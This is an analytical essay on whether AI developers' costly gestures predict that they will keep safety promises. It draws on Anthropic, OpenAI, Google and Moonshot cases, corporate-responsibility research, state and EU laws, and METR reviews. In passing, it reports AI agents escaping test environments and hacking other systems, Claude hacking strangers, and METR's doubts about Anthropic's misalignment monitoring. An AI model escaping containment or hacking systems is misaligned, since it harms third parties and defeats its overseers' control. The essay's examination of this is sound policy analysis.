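Anthropic's other conduct in 2026 was also mixed. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things that he thought were at odds with the company's image. They included the rewritten policy, a weaker framework for legal compliance with no binding rules on models used only inside the company, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state safety laws. He also listed a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim the company later walked back.

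According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied with his own list of costly acts, which included the Pentagon dispute, the delay of the Mythos model, unusually strict biological safeguards, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, and defended the rewritten policy as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that these acts were costly but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Both lists can be accurate, but someone who had seen only Amodei's would not have expected most of the items on Calvin's.

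Some newer promises will soon be easy to check. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Moonshot's missing material

Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above its predecessor's 33%. Customers might notice this small sacrifice, since people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills. On 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

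Six weeks is too short to show whether Moonshot will keep its other promises. The release of its next model will be better evidence, especially if a rival's model has overtaken Moonshot's on hacking tests by then.

### Comparing the cases

| Commitment | Was the price paid or promised? | What rivals were doing | What the developer did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons ban, 2018 | Some contracts given up at once, the rest promised | Microsoft and Amazon sought Pentagon work | Dropped the ban in 2025 and published a safety report late |
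| Anthropic's delay of Claude, 2022 | Paid | None had yet launched a popular chatbot | Released Claude in 2023 and later moved to the frontier |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Promised | Competing for the same chips | Reportedly never delivered it, but led on the White House pledges |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Paid, and still being paid | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon | Kept its two limits, restored no promise to pause, and delayed a model |
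| Moonshot's removal of hacking material, 2026 | Paid | Too recent to compare | Too recent to score |

In these cases, sacrifices that companies had already made look more reliable than those they promised, but partly by definition, since a company can't undo a past delay or refusal. It is more useful to ask whether the company keeps making similar sacrifices. Google did for a few years and then stopped. Anthropic released its first model as soon as the gap with its rivals had narrowed, though four years later it held back another model.

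Whether a developer keeps a commitment seems to depend more on its subject than on the developer's sacrifices in other areas. Anthropic kept its limits on military use but not its promise to stop for safety's sake. OpenAI mostly kept its promises to publish information but not its computing pledge. In no case did a developer make a sacrifice in one area and then clearly keep a demanding promise in another because of it.

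Competition weakened several of these commitments, but it doesn't fully explain how the developers behaved. Google and Anthropic both cited rivals' conduct as a reason for retreating, yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when a rival's willingness to accept them made refusal most damaging.

These cases don't give a reliable failure rate. They contain four expensive promises about future conduct: Google's weapons ban, OpenAI's computing pledge, Anthropic's pause commitment, and Anthropic's two limits on military use. Three of the four lapsed. Even if these four were a random sample from a large number of such promises, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because they are famous partly for the public failure of several of them. A developer that quietly gave its safety team all the chips it had promised would have attracted little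 attention, so the cases probably overstate how often such promises fail.

The four promises are also not independent. Anthropic made two of them, and all three companies compete for the same customers and chips, so a single change in the market can weaken several promises at once.

Most importantly, there is no comparison group of similar companies that never made a costly commitment. The obvious candidates, such as xAI and Mistral, are younger, have fewer published promises to break, and differ from the leading developers in money, staff and customers. Those differences could explain any gap in how well the two groups kept their promises.

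## How far should a costly commitment move an outsider's forecast?

AI developers have made too few costly commitments for anyone to measure how much such a commitment should change a forecast. An outsider can still put a rough number on each step of the reasoning, combine the numbers consistently and see which ones matter. The figures in the illustration below are guesses, although the low ones for promises that are expensive to keep roughly fit the developers' record.

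### An illustration with 100 developers

Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers are sincere, meaning they want to keep their safety promises even at some expense. Suppose also that 60% of the sincere developers and 20% of the others make a costly gesture, such as refusing a contract. Then 30 sincere developers and 10 others make the gesture, so a developer that has made it has a 75% chance of being sincere, up from 50%.

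Whether a company keeps a particular promise also depends on how much it gives up by doing so. Some promises, such as publishing a report on each new model, require little sacrifice. Suppose sincere companies keep 90% of these promises and the others keep 80%, since even an insincere company gains little by breaking them. Of the 40 companies that made the gesture, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 8 of the 10 others would then keep such a promise, or 87.5% overall. Without knowing about the gesture, the outsider would have forecast 85%.

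Commercial pressure makes other promises much harder to keep, such as a promise to delay a model while a rival is releasing one. Suppose sincere companies keep half of these promises and the others keep a tenth. Of the 40 companies that made the gesture, 16 keep the promise (15 of the 30 sincere ones and 1 of the other 10), or 40%. The forecast before the gesture was 30%.

The gesture raises the outsider's forecast by 2.5 percentage points for the cheap promise and 10 for the expensive one. In both cases, this is the rise in the chance that the company is sincere (25 points) multiplied by the difference sincerity makes (10 points for the cheap promise, 40 for the expensive one). The gesture is almost useless for predicting whether a company will keep promises that most companies keep anyway. It helps more with expensive promises, but the outsider should still expect a breach. The cost of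 the promise matters far more than the gesture, since an insincere company is more likely to keep a cheap promise than a sincere company is to keep an expensive one.

Moral licensing could shrink the gain. If making the gesture cuts the rate at which sincere companies keep expensive promises from 50% to 40%, then 13 of the 40 keep their word, or 32.5%, and most of the gain is gone. Below a rate of about 37%, the gesture would lower the forecast. Kuper and Bott's higher estimate of licensing, 0.18 standard deviations, would reduce the rate to about 43% and the forecast to 35%. Rotella and colleagues' estimate for people with an audience, 0.51 standard deviations, would reduce the forecast to 25%, which is lower than if the company had done nothing. Both estimates come from studies of individuals, not companies. If a sacrifice instead strengthens a company's resolve and raises the rate to 60%,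 the forecast is 47.5%.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table changes one guess at a time for the expensive promise, without any licensing.

| Guess changed | Forecast without the gesture | Forecast with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 40.0% | 10.0 |
| 20% of companies are sincere, not 50% | 18.0% | 27.1% | 9.1 |
| 80% of companies are sincere | 42.0% | 46.9% | 4.9 |
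| 40% of insincere companies make the gesture, not 20% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% of insincere companies make the gesture | 30.0% | 46.9% | 16.9 |
| Sincere companies keep 30% of such promises, not 50% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 5.0 |
| Sincere companies keep 80% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 17.5 |
| Insincere companies keep 30%, not 10% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 |

The outsider's starting opinion of the industry has a large effect on the forecast but a smaller effect on how much a costly commitment raises it. The commitment raises the forecast least when the outsider already trusts the company, because there is little doubt to remove.

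The gain depends most on how often insincere companies make the same gesture and how often sincere companies keep their promises under pressure. Even if no insincere company ever made the gesture, the forecast could not rise above 50%, the rate at which sincere companies keep such promises. A higher forecast requires believing that sincere companies usually keep very expensive promises, and the abandoned pause pledges give little support for that belief.

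### A gesture about a different harm

The illustration treats sincerity as a single quality, but a company may care about one harm and not another. Suppose half of all developers are sincere about military uses, and 70% of those are also sincere about testing, compared with 30% of the rest. Refusing a weapons contract still raises the chance that a company is sincere about military uses from 50% to 75%, but it raises the chance that the company is sincere about testing only from 50% to 60%. The forecast that it will keep an expensive testing promise rises from 30% to 34%.

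Evidence from ordinary firms suggests that the predictive value of a good deed depends on its subject. In *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, Minor (2015) compared product recalls by S&P 500 firms from 1991 to 2012, as reported in the Wall Street Journal, with the firms' KLD ratings from the year before. Some ratings concerned the products themselves, including the strictness of quality control. Others concerned local communities, including charitable giving and staff volunteering. After adjusting for size, profits and industry, Minor found that firms with good product ratings had fewer recalls than firms with bad ones. Firms with good community ratings had more recalls than firms without them.

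The detailed results give less reason to treat good deeds as a predictor than that summary suggests. Firms with good product ratings did no better than firms with neither good nor bad marks, so only the bad marks were informative. Those marks include past safety violations, so part of the result is that firms with past safety problems tend to have more of them. A recall is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a firm made a dangerous product or that it admitted a fault another firm would have hidden. The second reading would make generous firms look better, but it fits poorly with the other recall study, in which firms with strong social records were less likely to act proactively.

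The community result is the more useful warning about AI developers. A firm's generosity to its neighbours didn't predict safer products, even though raters count both as social responsibility. Refusing a contract and securing model weights are at least as different from each other, so one may not predict the other.

### The gestures that outsiders hear about

People usually start thinking about a company's character because a gesture made the news, while the chances for sacrifice that the company passed up are seldom reported. Suppose every developer has had five such chances, takes each one independently at the rates in the illustration, and gets publicity only for the ones it takes. Then 99% of the sincere companies and 67% of the others will have made at least one gesture. Hearing that a company has made a costly gesture therefore raises the chance that it is sincere only to about 60%,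 and the forecast that it will keep an expensive promise only to 34%.

An outsider who knew about all five chances could learn much more. A sincere company would typically take three of them, so a company that took only one is probably insincere, and the forecast for it falls to 16%. Taking three would raise the forecast to 45%. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly acts and Calvin's list of its lapses each provide part of this count.

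Attention can also distort the evidence in the opposite direction. In the illustration, companies that made the gesture break 60% of their expensive promises, and companies that didn't break 77%. Suppose journalists and watchdogs catch 90% of the breaches in the first group, because those companies are admired, but only half in the second, because those companies are obscure. The public record will then show breaches of 54% of promises for the first group and 38% for the second, so the companies that kept more promises will look worse. An outsider faces this problem when comparing scandals at Anthropic with those at a small developer that gets little scrutiny.

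*Hacking Global Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and Liskovich) found that firms invest in corporate social responsibility after a blow to their reputation, much as the penance effect predicts. An outsider should therefore check what happened to a company in the months before it made a prosocial gesture.

### Old gestures and repeated ones

A gesture also becomes weaker evidence with age, because companies change their leaders, owners and rivals. Suppose that each year there is a one in five chance of a change so large that the company is, in effect, replaced by one drawn at random from the industry. After three years, the chance that a company with the gesture is sincere has fallen from 75% to 63%, and the gesture raises the forecast for an expensive promise by only half as much. The true rate is unknown and surely varies. A company whose founder still controls it probably changes more slowly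 than one that has just replaced its chief executive.

Gestures by the same company usually share a cause, so a second gesture adds less evidence than an independent one would. A developer praised for one sacrifice has learned that sacrifices win praise, and it may have hired staff who expect more of them. Suppose that, of the companies that have made one gesture, 80% of the sincere ones and 60% of the others make a second. The second gesture then raises the chance of sincerity only from 75% to 80%, and the forecast for an expensive promise from 40% to 42%. If the two gestures were independent, the chance of sincerity would rise to 90% and the forecast to 46%.

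Investors seem to discount repeated good deeds. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, Flammer (2013) examined how share prices responded to environmental news about US companies between 1980 and 2009. Prices rose after responsible conduct and fell after irresponsible conduct, but both responses were weaker for companies with strong environmental records. The weaker rise makes sense, since investors learn little from another good deed by a company known for them. The weaker fall is harder to judge, because investors may be right to treat one lapse as out of character, or they may be giving the company too much credit.

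### Do observers give too much credit?

The clearest evidence that people give good deeds too much credit comes from experiments in which the deed can't be informative. In *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Chernev and Blair, 2015), 56 participants in an executive seminar tasted the same red wine. Half read that the winery gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association, and they rated the taste at 5.07 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the others. With so few people, the gap is only borderline evidence, and it came entirely from participants who knew little about wine.

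Three more experiments tested when a company's donations raise people's ratings of its products. In one, 194 people compared pictures of teeth before and after a whitening treatment. When a news organisation reported that the manufacturer gave to UNICEF, people rated the product 4.06 out of 7, against 3.32 without that information. When the company's own advertisement reported the donations, they did not raise the rating. In another, people who had first thought about companies that donate for publicity did not rate a hair treatment higher because its maker donated. In the last, 77 executives rated scanning software higher when its maker seemed to donate out of conviction, but only if they believed that companies should give back to society.

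People who judge an AI developer are mostly like the wine novices. They can't assess its safety tests, and they often hear about its sacrifices from journalists rather than advertisements. On this evidence, they are likely to think better of its testing than the sacrifice warrants. But the experiments concern product quality, not whether a company will keep its word, and it is more reasonable to infer a company's honesty from its generosity than to infer how its wine tastes.

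The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars companies from bribing foreign officials, and companies negotiate a settlement with prosecutors in nearly every case. In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) compared the penalties in 131 settlements from 1989 to 2016 with the revenue the bribes had brought in, which official guidelines use as the basis for penalties. For the same bribery revenue, a company whose KLD social responsibility score was one standard deviation above its industry's average paid about 30% less, or $6.6 million less on an average penalty of $22 million.

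Companies with good ratings might have committed milder offences in ways the case files don't record. To deal with this, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's home state. Firms in states with long codes for their population tend to have higher ratings, and there is no obvious reason a state's laws would affect how a subsidiary bribes officials abroad. With this method the reduction rose to 65%. Both percentages are somewhat too high because they are coefficients on a logarithmic scale read directly as percentages. The correct figures are about 26% and 48%, which are still large.

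The ratings weren't clearly related to how much the bribes earned or whether the company reported itself, so the discount doesn't look like a reward for milder bribery. It could still be a reward for co-operating during the negotiations, which is hard to measure. Companies in the sample also had slightly lower ratings than average. This may be because responsible companies bribe less, or because prosecutors are less willing to pursue them, in which case the fines understate the leniency.

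Share prices show a similar pattern, with more exceptions. *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) studied 178 legal and regulatory actions against firms between 1993 and 2003. It found that a firm's earlier good deeds softened the damage from the bad news, which it called an insurance effect, but only if those deeds were aimed at society at large rather than at the firm's trading partners.

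Minor found almost the reverse. Among roughly 200 product recalls, firms with good product ratings lost 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points less of their value, a difference of about $1 billion for the average firm. Firms with good community ratings had no protection, and those with middling ones lost more. The two studies look at different events. A recall raises doubts about product safety that charitable work doesn't resolve, whereas a lawsuit may raise broader doubts about a firm's character. Neither result proves that investors were mistaken, because a shareholder only has to predict the company's losses. If prosecutors go easy on firms with good reputations, the share price should fall less.

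Shiu and Yang's *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?* (2016) examined 1,384 pieces of bad news about 399 large US firms between 2000 and 2008. A good social responsibility rating in the same year gave a firm's share price no clear protection. A good record over the previous three years gave some, though the evidence was weak in several tests and the equations explained less than 4% of the variation in prices. This protection disappeared after a second piece of bad news, a loss they call a "credibility cliff". A developer with a long record of visible sacrifices might therefore get the benefit of the doubt over its first broken promise but not its second.

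### How leniency weakens a promise

If observers go easy on companies with good reputations, those companies have less to lose by breaking a promise. Suppose a developer would gain 60 by skipping a promised test, but outsiders would certainly find out and it would lose 70 in fines and reputation. It runs the test. If an earlier sacrifice makes everyone 30% more forgiving, the loss falls to 49 and the developer skips the test. The licensing in the illustration, from 50% to 40%, could therefore come from ordinary self-interest, even if nobody at the company feels morally entitled to break a promise.

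Minor builds this argument into a formal model. A manager takes care to avoid accidents until a little more care would cost as much as the expected loss it prevents. Goodwill reduces the loss from an accident, so the manager takes less care and accidents become more common. Observers who understand this will blame the firm somewhat more readily, which restores part of the incentive to take care. By contrast, good deeds that improve the firm's own operations make the manager's care more effective, so accidents become rarer.

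The recall figures fit the prediction about accidents, since firms with good community ratings had more of them. They don't fit the explanation as well, because investors didn't protect those firms, which therefore had no reason to relax. Minor suggests that some of the firms were insincere givers and that investors punished them when the recall exposed this. He could be right, but he added the insincere givers to the model after seeing the results, so the results don't test the idea. For AI developers, the risk is probably greatest where the likely penalty is mostly bad publicity, since goodwill can soften that more easily than a fixed legal fine.

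### The case for a larger update

The illustration may be too pessimistic because it treats all sincere companies as equally firm under pressure. Refusing a large contract takes firmness, so companies that do it should be firmer than the average sincere company. Suppose half of the sincere companies are firm and keep 80% of their expensive promises, while the rest are soft and keep 20%. The average is still 50%, and the forecast before any gesture is still 30%. If 90% of the firm companies, 30% of the soft ones and 20% of the insincere ones refuse the contract, the forecast for a company that refuses rises to 51%, a gain of 21 points instead of 10.

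This argument is sound if firmness carries over across subjects. People who are stubborn about one principle are often stubborn about others, and a company's leaders take part in most of its major decisions. But companies that signed the accord on Bangladeshi factories did not behave better elsewhere, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms. The larger update therefore seems right for promises closely related to the sacrifice. Someone forecasting whether Anthropic will keep its limits on autonomous weapons should give the refusal a great deal of weight.

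### The case for no update

Sceptics argue that competition eventually breaks every costly promise, whoever makes it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once predicted a substantial chance that the company's scaling policy would force it to pause. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%, according to Mowshowitz. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no faith in the policy from the start, asks people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, not by promises that haven't yet come due.

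In the illustration, this means that sincere companies keep expensive promises no more often than the others. If both keep a tenth, even a sincere gesture doesn't change the forecast. We can't rule this out from the record. Of the four expensive promises by AI developers that have come under pressure, one has held, but if every company kept only a tenth of such promises, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one of four held.

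Sceptics can be right to doubt a developer's promises and still misjudge how it will act. No promise required Anthropic to delay its next model in November, and competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the Pentagon.

For an expensive promise on an unrelated subject, though, the sceptics may be nearly right in practice. In the illustration, such a promise raises the forecast only from 30% to 34%. Adding a modest amount of licensing, at Kuper and Bott's higher estimate, brings it back to just under 30%, so two moderate adjustments cancel the whole gain.

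## What other evidence should an outsider weigh?

A company's sacrifice on an unrelated subject is weak evidence that it will keep a safety promise, so evidence about the promise itself will usually matter more. An outsider can look at how the company has treated similar promises, what it would give up by keeping this one, whether anyone would notice a breach, who can rewrite the promise, and whether breaking it carries a legal penalty.

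### The record on similar promises

The illustration started with a 30% forecast that a company would keep an expensive promise. Suppose that figure rests on ten comparable promises, of which companies kept three. If the company in question then keeps one such promise, the forecast rises to four out of eleven, or 36%. If it keeps three, the forecast rises to six out of thirteen, or 46%. Refusing a contract because of a different harm raised the same forecast only to 34%. Counting promises this way is cautious, because it gives the company's own conduct no more weight than that of its rivals.

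Research on ordinary firms found that those that had done harm tended to do more harm, which supports relying on a developer's record, especially its failures. But a single breach doesn't settle whether a developer will keep its other promises, as xAI's later compliance with its limit on dishonesty shows.

A clean record of keeping promises can mislead if the company never had a reason to break them. For example, Anthropic's good record of following its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) leaves out the pause commitment, which the company withdrew before it could apply. An outsider should therefore count mainly the promises that came due when the company had a reason to break them, and there are very few of these.

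### What keeping the promise would cost

The best guide to whether an AI developer will keep a promise is probably how much it would have to give up to do so. Developers have a better record on promises to publish information than on promises to pause, which suggests as much.

Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that cut into returns, so even a company with good intentions would have to act like a profit maximiser. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 19 months later. Its six-week training delay in November 2026 fits the argument less well.

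Pressure can also distort a company's judgement about whether a promise applies, which is harder to spot than an open breach. Karnofsky made this criticism of the old RSP, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, when a company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, a finding that allows a release is weaker evidence than one that holds it back.

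### Whether outsiders could see a breach

Outsiders can check within minutes whether a company has published what it promised to, but for promises about internal testing or security they depend on the company's own reports, which are often vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

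Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates her point. One of its main claims is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It is hard to say what evidence, short of a catastrophe, would show that this is wrong.

Sometimes the company doesn't notice the lapse either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The disclosure is a good sign of candour, but for most of a year an outsider could have found no reported problem and wrongly concluded that there was none.

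Most of the evidence that visibility improves conduct comes from other industries. Some chemical firms, for example, began to pollute less than their rivals once outsiders monitored them.

### Who can rewrite the promise

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The first lasted almost thirteen months and version 3.0 lasted five weeks. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because the company can change it at any time.

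The number of revisions is weak evidence by itself, because some revisions tighten the rules. Version 3.2, for example, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic logs its changes and publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions, so readers can check whether each change tightened or loosened the rules.

Several people inside and outside the company can also object to a breach. Williams and Freund describe an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk rivals already create. Williams and Freund would have liked firmer commitments, such as minimum spending on the safety goals.

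These controls mainly guard against a developer quietly breaking a commitment, and do much less to stop it from openly changing one. Anthropic already had the officer and the Trust when it withdrew the pause commitment. No study has tested whether such arrangements make AI developers more likely to keep their promises.

### What the law adds

Legislators have begun to penalise companies for breaking safety promises they wrote themselves. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, they must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or misstate their compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney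 general can sue for the penalties.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, and companies that sign it agree to write and follow a safety framework. A template by METR (2025), based mainly on the code, has sections on identifying risks, deciding which are acceptable, and estimating when models will reach a higher risk tier. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in July 2025. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, and they must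 show in some other way that they comply.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the framework rules | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; signers of the code also follow a framework |
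| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. California's legislators originally proposed a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also removed a requirement for independent audits and let developers send a state office summaries of their risk assessments of internally used models instead of publishing the assessments.

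Small fines don't seem to deter large companies much, judging by how often the Business Roundtable's signatories and their peers broke federal rules. The nuclear industry's inspections, backed by a regulator that could close a plant, worked better. On that evidence, the European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market should deter developers more than California's fine, although a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

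Companies still write the rules that these state laws enforce. Gallagher reports policy analyst Dean Ball's view that this may be a strength, since the technology changes too fast for officials to set the best standards. She replies that companies left to write their own rules will settle on weak ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed resemble what the industry was already doing.

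The state laws may not last, either. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. In June two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

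### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it supported fines for companies that break their frameworks and gave the RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and made that its framework for SB 53 instead of the RSP.

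Anthropic said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, describing what it believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei later defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. The argument has some force, because a company that could be fined for breaking any part of its most ambitious policy would probably write a less ambitious one.

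Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the RSP, because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, since the company designed it to be easy to pass. The framework does cover some hazards that the RSP no longer lists, including cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, but an outsider who judged it only by its range of topics would get too favourable an impression. Reading only the RSP would lead them to overestimate what the law can enforce.

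In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't "quietly" abandon commitments. Eight weeks after the law took effect, the company openly abandoned its pause commitment, which was in its voluntary RSP. Even if the RSP had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the law would only have required the company to publish and explain the change, which it did.

The law gives outsiders more assurance about other promises in the RSP. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires and with those under the EU code. Anthropic would therefore gain little by dropping its promise to publish them.

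### What outside reviewers found

Independent experts can test a company's claims about itself if the company gives them access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic responded with planned changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account.

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". On 20 October, METR published a review of that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report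 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the methods behind the estimate would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Limited capability protects the public only until the next models arrive, and it is not evidence that a company will keep its promises about safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

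Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis.

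Reviewers with greater access raised a more specific challenge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's announcement to investors about its threshold for speeding up AI research came five days later.

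*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how the public and private versions differed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was literally true, but it would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

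A weakness of outside review is that readers may have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable aim. Cotra warns that when reviewers publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

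Reviews have changed what Anthropic publishes. Whether reviewed developers keep more of their promises is unknown, because so few have allowed this much scrutiny. Letting reviewers in is also a sacrifice, and it is more useful to outsiders than most because they learn about the safeguards directly instead of inferring them from the company's character.

### Subpoenas and investigations

Regulators can demand documents that a company would not show a reviewer. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and contacted people at other AI companies.

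The FTC has long used its power over unfair or deceptive practices to treat a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving customers. If it applied the same reasoning to safety promises, breaking a voluntary document such as the RSP could have legal consequences that SB 53 doesn't impose.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Each company had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

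An open inquiry shows only that officials think something is worth investigating. Regulators tend to look at famous companies, and in the European case they are following up incidents that the companies disclosed themselves, so a more secretive developer might have escaped attention. A formal finding that a company misled the public should carry far more weight, because it would add to the kind of record that predicts later conduct.

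### Applying the list to OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If the leading developers agreed and OpenAI then reached a limit before its safeguards were ready, an outsider would want to know whether it would stop.

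OpenAI's record on similar promises, including the superalignment pledge and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, is discouraging. But Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents.

Stopping could be extremely expensive, but less so than under a unilateral promise, because rivals would have to stop too. This is the proposal's main advantage over Anthropic's old pause commitment. The advantage disappears if an important competitor stays out, and US antitrust law may limit how far members could punish one that cheated.

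Whether outsiders could detect a breach depends on how the commitment is measured. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A published perplexity figure would be as easy to check as xAI's old limit on dishonesty. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. Someone would still have to judge whether safeguards were "adequate", and the proposal doesn't settle who that would be.

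The limits are also meant to change over time, so somebody would have the power to raise them. SB 53 would not apply to the limits unless OpenAI wrote them into its safety framework, and even then OpenAI could amend the framework if it published its reasons.

For now, the chance that OpenAI would stop at such a limit is probably lower than the 30% used in the illustration, perhaps 15% or 20%. A sacrifice by OpenAI on some other issue would raise that estimate by a few percentage points at most. Agreement by its main rivals, a measure that outsiders run themselves, and a limit written into its legally binding framework would each justify a larger increase.
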